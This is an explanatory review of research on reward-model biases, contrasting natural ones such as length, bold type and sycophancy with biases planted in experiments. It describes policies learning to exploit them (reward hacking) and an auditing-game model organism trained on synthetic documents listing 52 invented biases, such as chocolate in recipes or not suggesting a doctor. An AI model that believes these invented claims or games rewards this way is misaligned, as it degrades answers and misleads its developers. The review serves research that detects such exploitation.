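# How natural reward model biases differ from planted ones

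## Reward models, their biases, and two ways a bias gets in

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the basic procedure into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally optimizes the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy.

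Reward models exist because much of what people want from an answer is hard to state as a rule. Most readers can tell which of two replies to someone panicking before a presentation is better, but would struggle to say exactly why. A reward model learns to use any feature that helps predict people's choices, including some that have little to do with quality. If long answers won more often than short ones in the training data, for example, it may end up rewarding length itself. A natural bias is an unintended preference like this, which the reward model acquires from its data, its base model or its training. Researchers also add preferences, called planted biases, to a reward model or a simulated reward on purpose to see how a policy responds to them. How far findings about planted biases apply to natural ones depends on how similar the two kinds are.

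### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the answer that the annotator preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. To connect numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), it gives

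P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that an annotator prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the annotator chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70 and the update is much larger, raising B's score and lowering A's.

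The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. A more serious problem is that many different scoring functions can explain the same comparisons, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger sample does not fix this. If the longer answer in a dataset is always the more complete one as well, a function that scores length and a function that scores completeness fit the data equally well.

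### Optimizing a policy against the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted policy then writes the answers for the next round. Best-of-N is simpler and doesn't change the weights. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

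Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. For each answer the optimized policy produces, we divide the answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over many answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-N, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes it as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

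In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the score, equal to the KL divergence times a weight β. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A modest bias can therefore have a large effect when β is small. If a reward model gives 0.7 extra points to answers in bold type, then at β = 1 optimization doubles the odds of a bold answer relative to an otherwise identical plain one. At β = 0.1 it multiplies those odds by about 1,100.

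The proxy reward is the score that a developer optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that the score should measure. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Observing overoptimization directly would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy models on answer pairs labelled by the gold model, and used its score as the true reward. As they optimized policies against the proxies, the gold score first rose and then fell.

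### What counts as a bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a definition that a researcher can compute. It rests on counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. The strength of a reward model's preference for an attribute is

average over prompts and pairs of [ r(answer with the attribute) − r(answer without it) ]

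If bold type changes the scores of three answers by +0.9, +0.4 and −0.1, the strength is 0.4. A positive strength counts as a bias only if people do not want the change, since a reward model ought to favour some attributes, such as correct arithmetic. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested this second condition with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of people. The condition was met if the model preferred the version without the attribute more than half the time.

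Other researchers define bias differently, which affects how to read their numbers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, consider a model unbiased if it picks the formatted version of an answer about 50% of the time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead used the rate at which people pick it as the target, collecting three human judgements on each sampled pair. A reward model that picks lists 80% of the time is badly biased by the first standard but unbiased by the second if people also pick lists 80% of the time.

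Perfect counterfactual pairs do not exist. A language model that rewrites an answer to add jargon will probably also change its length and rhythm. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer to add the attribute, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both answers in the pair carried traces of the rewriter. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used rewriters from three companies and asked for minimal edits, but could not guarantee that nothing else had changed.

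### Six natural biases

The table gives one pair of answers for each of six biases that researchers have documented. The pairs for length, formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of answering independently) follow the pattern of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The pair for confident tone follows *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which puts an expression of doubt in front of otherwise identical answers. The other two pairs are simple illustrations.

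| Bias | Prompt | Answer with the lower score | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Why should I exercise? | "It strengthens the heart and lowers stress." | "There are a number of reasons, among which one might count a stronger heart and, in addition to that, lower stress." |
| Formatting | Why should I exercise? | "It strengthens the heart and lowers stress." | The same two benefits as a bulleted list with bold headings |
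| Confident tone | What is the capital of Australia? | "I'm not certain, but I think it is Sydney." | "It is Sydney." |
| Sycophancy | Modern art is just lazy, isn't it? | "Some of it is quick to make, but much of it takes years of training." | "You're right, and it's perceptive of you to notice." |
| Self-preference | How long do I boil an egg? | "Seven minutes", in the usual phrasing of an unrelated model | "Seven minutes", in the usual phrasing of the reward model's own family |
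| Position | Which planet is the largest? (four options) | "D) Jupiter", with Jupiter last in the list | "A) Jupiter", with Jupiter first in the list |

Self-preference and position fit the definition less neatly than the other biases. People don't care whether Jupiter comes first in a list, so its position shouldn't change the score. The term self-preference comes from work on language models that judge answers, including their own. The most similar bias in reward models is what Fein and colleagues call model-style sensitivity, a tendency to raise or lower scores according to how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing.

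This list of biases could be longer or divided more finely. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length separately from verbosity (needless detail or repetition) and counts a preference for assertive language and a response to hedging as two biases.

### Where natural biases come from

Annotators' habits are one source of bias. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined, people tended to choose answers that were longer, had more bold type and lists, and opened affirmatively. Annotators are also a small group, and their tastes may differ from those of the eventual users. Some habits may come from the difficulty of the job. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false.

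AI-written labels add further biases. Many datasets use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the annotator, and Zhang and colleagues found that its preferences for these formats were typically stronger than people's. It also favoured emojis and hyperlinks, which the human annotators did not. The tendency was weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the questions were narrower. If so, the wording of the labelling task is also a source of bias.

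The base model also matters, because a reward model starts out as a language model that already has tendencies. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly above others. They also tested three reward models that share a training pipeline but differ in base model, to see how the biases vary with it.

A bias can also come from skew in the data, even when the annotators have done nothing wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 2,500 examples from the training set of several widely used reward models and looked at the pairs in which only one answer was laid out as a list or similar structure. The annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. A list is often the better way to set out an answer, so the annotators may well have been right each time. But the labels don't include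 their reasons, so a reward model can learn to reward lists even where they don't help. Correcting the skew also has risks. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, whose developers had curated the data against wordiness, marked down correct answers for being long.

### Three places to plant a bias

An experimenter can plant a bias in the preference labels. Zhang and colleagues removed the examples with bold type or lists from a dataset, then mixed in a small share of new pairs in which the preferred answer had this formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. A reward model learns a planted bias the same way it learns a natural one, by fitting comparisons. The experimenter knows what caused the bias, but has to measure its size and can't be sure it is limited to the intended feature.

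Planting in the score itself gives tighter control. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which a language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. A second judge looks for one feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer by itself, and the policy trains on

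proxy score = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the experimenters knew both the feature and its exact price. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used a similar device to check their search for biases. They added a fixed amount to a reward model's score whenever an answer contained, say, a bulleted list, and then saw whether the search proposed lists as a candidate.

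The third place is the policy's own training documents. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on synthetic texts about what a grader rewards. In one copy's texts, the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, and in the other's it does the opposite. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model acts on its beliefs about the grader. This design changes no reward model, and the policy learns about the bias from the documents instead of finding it by trial and error, as it would have to in ordinary reinforcement learning.

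### What a known bias buys, and what it may leave out

Wang, Hao and colleagues give three reasons why exploitation of natural biases is hard to study. True quality is usually unobservable, so a rising score may mean better answers or better exploitation. A judge has many biases at once, so unwanted behavior in the policy can rarely be traced to just one. And nobody knows at which training step the exploitation began, so there is no known starting point against which to check a detection method. A planted bonus helps with all three problems because the experimenter can subtract it from the score, count the answers that receive it, and identify when the score and that count start to rise together.

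This helps only partly, because the clean score in CHERRL comes from a language model with natural biases of its own. "Clean" means only that nobody has added the bonus. The simplicity that makes planted biases convenient is also a concern, because natural biases may differ from them in four properties.

One difference is that a natural bias can be tied to quality. Length and structure carry some information about how good an answer is, so a developer who removes all credit for them also removes some deserved credit. A planted bonus for a particular word is designed to carry no such information, although the word may still happen to appear more often in good answers.

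Natural biases can also depend on the prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. The simplest planted biases add a fixed bonus whatever the prompt, though experimenters could plant one that applies only to certain topics.

Biases also differ in how many features they involve. Fein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. Deleting a single direction in the reward model's internal activations largely removes the first kind. The second kind, which includes sycophancy, resists this treatment and seems to draw on many interacting cues. A planted bias usually involves one feature, or two at most.

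The fourth property is shifting under optimization. Researchers test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, the audit distribution, but a policy under optimization drifts towards its own answers, the policy-induced distribution. A bias that looks small on the audit distribution can be large on the policy-induced one. Lamparth and colleagues describe one form of this, which they call bias substitution, in which a developer suppresses one bias, such as length, and optimization pressure moves to a correlated feature, such as confident tone. After an experimenter removes a single planted bonus, the policy can still turn to the natural biases in the clean score, and an experimenter who tracks only the planted feature would not see this happen.

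## Experiments that plant a bias on purpose

The most direct way to compare natural and planted biases is to measure both with the same test. Zhang and colleagues tested seven released models for six format preferences, then planted two of these (bold type and lists) in their own reward models and repeated the test. They then trained policies against the planted reward models to see how much the policies used each format.

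### Format biases in released models

For the test, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from LMSYS-Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users chose between two models' answers. Seven small open-weight models answered these prompts. For each of the six formats, the researchers selected answers that used it and removed only the format, which gave 200 counterfactual pairs per format. The win rate is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the formatted version, with a tie counting as half a win. With 200 pairs, a model with no preference can score about 7 points above or below 50% by chance.

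| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise model (Llama-3-8B) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
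| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias are reward models that score answers individually, while GPT-4 Turbo, Skywork-Critic and the pairwise model compare two answers. Zephyr is a chat model whose score for an answer reflects how much more likely preference training made that answer. Zephyr's figure for lists is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues give 50% in their summary and 82% in their detailed breakdown.

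Almost all the models here prefer bold type, and only Zephyr leans against it. The models differ on emojis. Skywork-Critic picks the version with emojis 97% of the time, while FsfairX picks it only 15% of the time, which is also a strong bias, but against emojis.

Zhang and colleagues trace some of these differences to the training data. FsfairX was trained on 700,000 comparisons in which the preferred answers had more bold type and lists than the rejected ones, but slightly fewer emojis and exclamation marks. Its biases point the same way in all four cases, but their strength could not have been guessed from the dataset alone. They report that bold type appeared in 2.40% of the preferred answers and 1.74% of the rejected ones, and lists in 14.99% and 10.77%. Both formats were about 1.4 times as common among the preferred answers, yet FsfairX picks bold 95.5% of the time and lists only 68.5%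 of the time.

Formatting can also outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow and preferred the one with more rigorous mathematics. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 switched to that one. They give only two such cases, which don't show how often these reversals happen.

### Planting bold type and lists

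For the planting experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, keeping only pairs whose GPT-4 ratings differed by more than one point. They trained a baseline reward model on the data without the formatted samples, then trained others with different numbers of planted pairs mixed in. The planted pairs were made in the same way as the test pairs. All the reward models were built on Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta.

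| Planted share of the data | Bold win rate (bold pairs added) | List win rate (list pairs added) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

Very little data is enough to plant a bias. A share of 0.7%, or at most about 500 pairs, raised the list win rate from 51% to 77.5% and the bold win rate from 57.5% to 88%. The list preference made most of its gain at the smallest share and then levelled off, while the bold preference rose slowly at first and jumped between 0.35% and 0.7%.

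Another of their reward models, trained from the same base model on the same kind of data with nothing deleted or added, shows the natural biases for comparison. It chose bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. Planted bold data making up 0.7% of the total therefore produced almost exactly the natural win rate for bold, while twice that share of planted list data produced a win rate well short of the natural one for lists.

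Two reward models with the same win rate may have learned different things. The planted pairs teach a model to prefer the bold version when the words are identical. In the natural data, bold type appears alongside other features of the better answers, such as more detail or clearer sections. The test removes those features by design, so a win rate of 88% or 89% doesn't show whether the preference for bold is linked to them.

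The baseline model preferred bold type 57.5% of the time, even though its reward training data contained none. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias, but the figure amounts to 115 pairs out of 200, and a model with no preference would land at least that far from 50% about one time in 25. If the preference is real, a likely source is the base model, Llama-3-8B-it, which uses bold type in roughly two fifths of its own answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the base model. Since the starting point may not have been neutral, the planted bold bias is best measured as the rise from 57.5%.

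When they planted both biases together using equal amounts of bold and list data, the bold bias tended to dominate. They don't explain why or give win rates for that mixture, but the result fits the table, where 0.7% of bold data has a larger effect than 0.7% of list data. They compensated by using twice as much list data, 1.4% against 0.7%, and got win rates of 83% for bold and 80% for lists.

### What the policies did with the planted biases

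Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO) and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO trains a policy on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They used an offline version, in which the policy generates all its answers before training starts, and an online, iterative version, in which the policy trains on one batch, generates new answers, and trains again on those. PPO also uses new answers as the policy changes.

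The first experiment used offline DPO with Llama-3-8B-it as the policy. The policy wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The experiment compared the baseline reward model with versions that had a planted bias toward bold type, lists or both. All four resulting policies used more bold type and more lists than before training, and the bold-planted reward model led to more bold type than the baseline did.

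More surprisingly, the policy trained on the baseline reward model's choices still wrote more lists, even though that reward model was indifferent to them on the test pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted samples from the reward data is not enough. It may also be that the reward model favoured fuller or better organized answers, and that those answers tended to contain lists. That would be entanglement, in which a format spreads although the reward model does not reward it directly.

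The second experiment switched to an earlier training stage of a Llama-3 model, whose answers contained hardly any bold type, and to the reward model with both biases planted. Each method received the same number of reward model judgements. The table shows how often the resulting policies used each format. The last column is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers.

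| Policy | Planted bias in the reward model | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | bold and lists | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% |
| Iterative DPO | bold and lists | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% |
| PPO | bold and lists | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | none | 41.5% | 48.74% | 31.3% |
| OpenRLHF PPO | none | 7.85% | 57.44% | 33.39% |

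The online methods picked up far more of the planted bias than offline DPO. After its first round, with 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO was already about as biased as offline DPO after 60,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since a policy that generates new answers throughout training keeps finding new ways to earn reward.

The bottom two rows complicate this account. They describe policies that other teams had trained from the same starting point, using reward models without planted biases. RLHFlow's policy used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the policies trained on the planted reward model, and OpenRLHF's used more lists than any of them. Those reward models had learned from more preference data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The online experiment also has no run with the unplanted baseline reward model, so we can't tell how much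 of the rise from 0.37% to 26.9% came from the planting, and natural biases alone can evidently produce a rise of that size.

The benchmark scores don't show whether the answers improved. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for bold type, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time in the paired test. The planted formats spread under both iterative DPO and PPO, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, rose from the starting policy's 76.9% to 80.5% under iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% under PPO.

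Best-of-N had a milder effect. As N grew, all four reward models from the first experiment selected more answers with bold type and lists. With both biases planted, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. That is a modest change for a reward model that picked bold in 83% of the test pairs. The win rate measures how often bold wins when everything else is equal, not how much it adds to the score. Best-of-N candidates also differ in content, so a small bonus for bold changes the choice only when their scores are otherwise close. For some prompts, the candidates may also all use bold or all lack it, in which case the bias can't affect the choice.

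### Fifty-two invented biases

Preferences for bold type and lists could apply to almost any answer. Researchers connected with Anthropic have planted a very different set of preferences. Earlier in 2025 they ran an auditing game in which four teams tried to identify a hidden flaw that the researchers had planted in a model, known as a model organism. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model organism on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the model and its training data.

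The flaw was a tendency to exploit 52 invented reward model biases, which the policy learned about from synthetic documents that described them as facts. Most of the biases apply only in a particular setting. The examples below come from the replication post and from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect what a model has learned in fine-tuning.

| When the bias applies | What earns credit |
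|---|---|
| The answer contains Python code | Variable names in camelCase, against the usual convention |
| The answer contains JavaScript | Leaving out semicolons |
| The answer is in Hindi | Avoiding English loanwords |
| The user asks for a recipe | Chocolate as an ingredient, however unsuitable |
| The answer mentions a chemical element | Its atomic number in brackets |
| The answer contains numbers | At least one decimal place |
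| The question is about sport | Asking which teams the user likes |
| The question is about health | Not suggesting a doctor |

No reward model had these biases, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a score from two runs of a language-model classifier. The first run listed the biases that could apply to a given prompt and answer. The second listed the biases that the answer exhibited. The score was the number of biases that appeared on both lists. A hummus recipe with chocolate and "2.0 cloves of garlic" would earn two points, one for the chocolate and one for the decimal. Chocolate in an answer about dog care would earn none, because the chocolate bias applies only to recipes.

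To train the policy, they sampled six answers per prompt, four of them with instructions to maximize the reward model's score. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and trained with DPO. They divided 51 biases between training and testing, rewarding 46 and holding out five. They removed any example in which one of the five was applied or could have been. Kocher and colleagues report that one of the held-out biases favours colour words in Spanish answers.

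Sheshadri and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts for each of the five held-out biases and for each of five trained ones. DPO made the policy exploit both groups of biases more often. DPO had never reinforced the use of colour words in Spanish, but the policy had been trained on text saying that reward models score them highly. The policy seems to have learned a general habit of doing what reward models supposedly score highly.

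This result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the policy to copy the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more and the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their filter had missed some answers in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Copying those answers would teach the policy to leave the bias out. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so it would learn nothing about a bias that neither answer uses.

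Other signs suggest that the model links the 52 biases internally. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the policy cited a country's population, added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. Kocher and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's next-word scores with the original's to find the words whose scores had risen most consistently. Terms such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" were near the top, but several forms of "AI" were higher, presumably because every document was about AI reward models. Natural biases may not be linked in this way, because a policy that learns to write longer answers in ordinary training need not learn that reward models also give higher scores to bold type.

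The design shows that researchers can plant biases that depend on the prompt. The dependence is sharper than in most natural cases, because each bias either applies or doesn't, and the researchers wrote the conditions. The score also leaves out quality. A good recipe and a bad one get the same score for including chocolate, so the experiment can't show what happens when a bias conflicts with quality or coincides with it.

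### Planted errors beside natural ones

An earlier study, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022), did measure quality, and it compared planted errors with natural ones. It used small translation and summarization models, and also Sudoku. In the Sudoku task, the policy received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid, read row by row, and had to supply the rest. Pang and colleagues chose Sudoku because false correlations are hard to control in ordinary text, whereas a grid's validity can be checked with a simple rule.

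The researchers first planted a labelling error. The reward model's training data contained a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. The half labelled valid included 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the total, all ending in 7. No other grid ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on a held-out test, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. A policy trained with reinforcement learning against this reward model soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. Its average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that over 80% of its grids were valid, but the true share never reached 15%. A policy trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, errors included, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

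In a second experiment, the labels were all correct, but the examples were skewed so that 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number in the last row. Checking that row for repeats was enough to get almost every label right, and the reward model scored 99.9% on its test. The policy learned to avoid repeats in the last row, but 92.8% of the grids that passed this check early in training were still invalid. Pang and colleagues use this experiment to model naturally occurring correlations, though they arranged the skew themselves. The bias is closer to a natural one than the final 7 was, because the feature carries real information. A valid Sudoku can't have repeats in its last row, though it must also satisfy the other rules.

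They also studied a bias that nobody had planted, in Chinese-English translation. They trained the reward model on translations in which experts had marked errors, and it learned to predict whether each word fell in an error-free stretch. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The policy's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained by imitation.

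When Pang and colleagues repeated the training, the policy overused different words. In one run it kept inserting "conduct", writing for example that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". In another it overused "in accordance with". An experimenter who plants a bias toward a final 7 knows to count 7s, but here nobody could have named the feature in advance, and it changed from run to run. Pang and colleagues suspected that if they banned one such word, the policy would overuse another or develop a habit that was harder to spot.

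They also describe errors that come from gaps in the training data. In another Sudoku experiment, every training grid ended in 1. The reward model wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. A similar gap affected a summarization policy whose reward model checked whether summaries were faithful to the source articles. The reward model's training data included no summaries shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words), and it happened to score very short ones highly. Over 90% of the policy's summaries shrank to two tokens or fewer.

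The study shows that these failures can happen, but Pang and colleagues say it doesn't measure how easily. The models were tiny by current standards. In the first Sudoku experiment, the researchers also tuned the KL penalty to maximize reward, which gave the policy more room to exploit the error.

### Dose, cause and known truth

CHERRL, the environment in which a judge adds a fixed bonus for one feature, lets researchers double a bias without changing anything else, which they can't do in natural data. Wang and colleagues planted four biases in it, which favored particular words, a set layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. It never learned to use blessings in instruction following or the set layout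 in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced either by chance.

In the six runs that did go wrong, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. One possible explanation for the spread is how the feature related to success in the first 60 steps, measured as the odds of finding it in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, this ratio was 0.53 on one set of tasks and 0.57 on the other, meaning self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and exploitation began only after step 450. For particular words and for blessings, the ratio was close to 1, and exploitation began between steps 68 and 116. The order was the same with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0 instead of 0.5. A bias that interferes with the task thus takes longer to discover, at least for this one policy.

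Planting also helps establish a cause. The reward models in Zhang and colleagues' dose series differ mainly in the planted pairs, so the pairs must account for most of the rise in the win rate. For FsfairX, there is only a correlation between its training data and its preferences, and it explains little, as the equal ratios for bold type and lists show. Known truth is the rarest of the three advantages. Sudoku provides it fully, because anyone can check a grid. CHERRL uses the judge's score before the bonus as a substitute. The bold and list experiments have neither, so their benchmark gains are hard to interpret.

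These designs mostly leave out the connection to quality that Lamparth and colleagues attribute to natural biases. A final 7 is informative only because of the planted errors, and chocolate is not a sign of a good hummus recipe. The highest ratio in CHERRL was 1.09, so even there no planted feature was much more common in good answers than in bad ones. The second Sudoku experiment comes closest to an entangled bias, but it has a single feature and a task with exact rules.

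Planting several related biases at once is rarer still. The 52 invented biases each add one point independently of the others. CHERRL allows combinations, but Wang and colleagues planted one bias per run. Zhang and colleagues combined two and had to adjust the mixture by hand when bold began to dominate. Nobody in these experiments planted a group of features that tend to occur together and each indicate quality, as length, structure and detail seem to in ordinary preference data.

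## Tests of released reward models with paired answers

Researchers know which feature to look for when they have planted a bias, but in a released reward model they have to find the feature first and then measure how much it changes the score. They use counterfactual pairs for both. The test needs only the model's scores, so outsiders can run it without seeing the training data.

### From one answer to a pair

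To make a pair, researchers usually take an ordinary answer from a language model and have another language model add or remove one attribute, such as jargon, with instructions to leave everything else alone. The reward model scores both versions, and people or an AI judge choose between them.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why it is misleading to skip the rewriting and just compare the average scores of answers with and without the attribute. If the negative answers in a dataset also contained more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that ignores sentiment and only penalizes typos would seem to prefer positive answers. Rewriting solves this problem only if the rewriter changes nothing but the attribute, and it often changes other things too.

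Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews and FsfairX, one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and left the others clean. The first letter shouldn't affect the score, so any effect that a method found would be an error. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to begin with the other kind of letter, and corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the opening vowel appeared to lower the score by two points. To correct for this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite. This restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

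The double rewrite is guaranteed to work under two assumptions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and those changes must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. A fixed planted bonus meets the second assumption, but a natural bias may not. If a reward model rewards length only in tidy answers, a rewriter that tidies everything will make the length bias look stronger than it is in ordinary answers, and a second rewrite won't correct that.

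On released models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than simply comparing averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Fein and colleagues found length biases in every model they tested, though not all in the same direction.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social biases, estimates what each preference would be if both texts had the same length. This adjustment changed the scores by at most 0.11 for sentences that fit or contradict a stereotype. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer outscored another. They tested each reason in both directions, adding the proposed behaviour to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. Across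 three reward models, only 38% to 48% of the proposals moved the score as expected both times. In a separate check, two AI judges gave the rewrites an average of more than 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should, so clumsy editing probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

### A search through Skywork-V2-8B

Most paired tests begin with a list of suspected biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had a language model draw up the list. They wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice and Python debugging, and generated prompts for each. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. The researchers then gave a language model several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and it proposed attributes that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The instructions didn't mention reward model biases, so that the language model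 wouldn't just repeat the known ones.

The search then ran in rounds. Rewriters made pairs for each attribute, and the search kept the attributes that the reward model favored most and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favored least. A language model wrote variations on these for the next round. The most surprising result, triple spaces, began with a typo in one sampled answer, which led to the candidate "minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalized such errors and the next variation, repeated words, but it rewarded extra spacing between words, which led to triple spaces.

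The search produced 17 candidate attributes from seven of the 20 topics. In tests on prompts not used in the search, the reward model significantly preferred answers with the attribute, and the judge significantly preferred answers without it, for ten of the candidates. The table gives the range across three rewriters.

| Topic | Attribute | Points added | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official, without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
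| AI consciousness | Technical terms explained in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| AI consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Politics | An opening that promises objective analysis | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
| Politics | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
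| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting it | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

In three of the seven failures, the reward model had a real preference, but the judge didn't clearly object to it. For instance, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points, but the judge was indifferent. In the other four, the reward model's preference wasn't consistent enough across rewriters.

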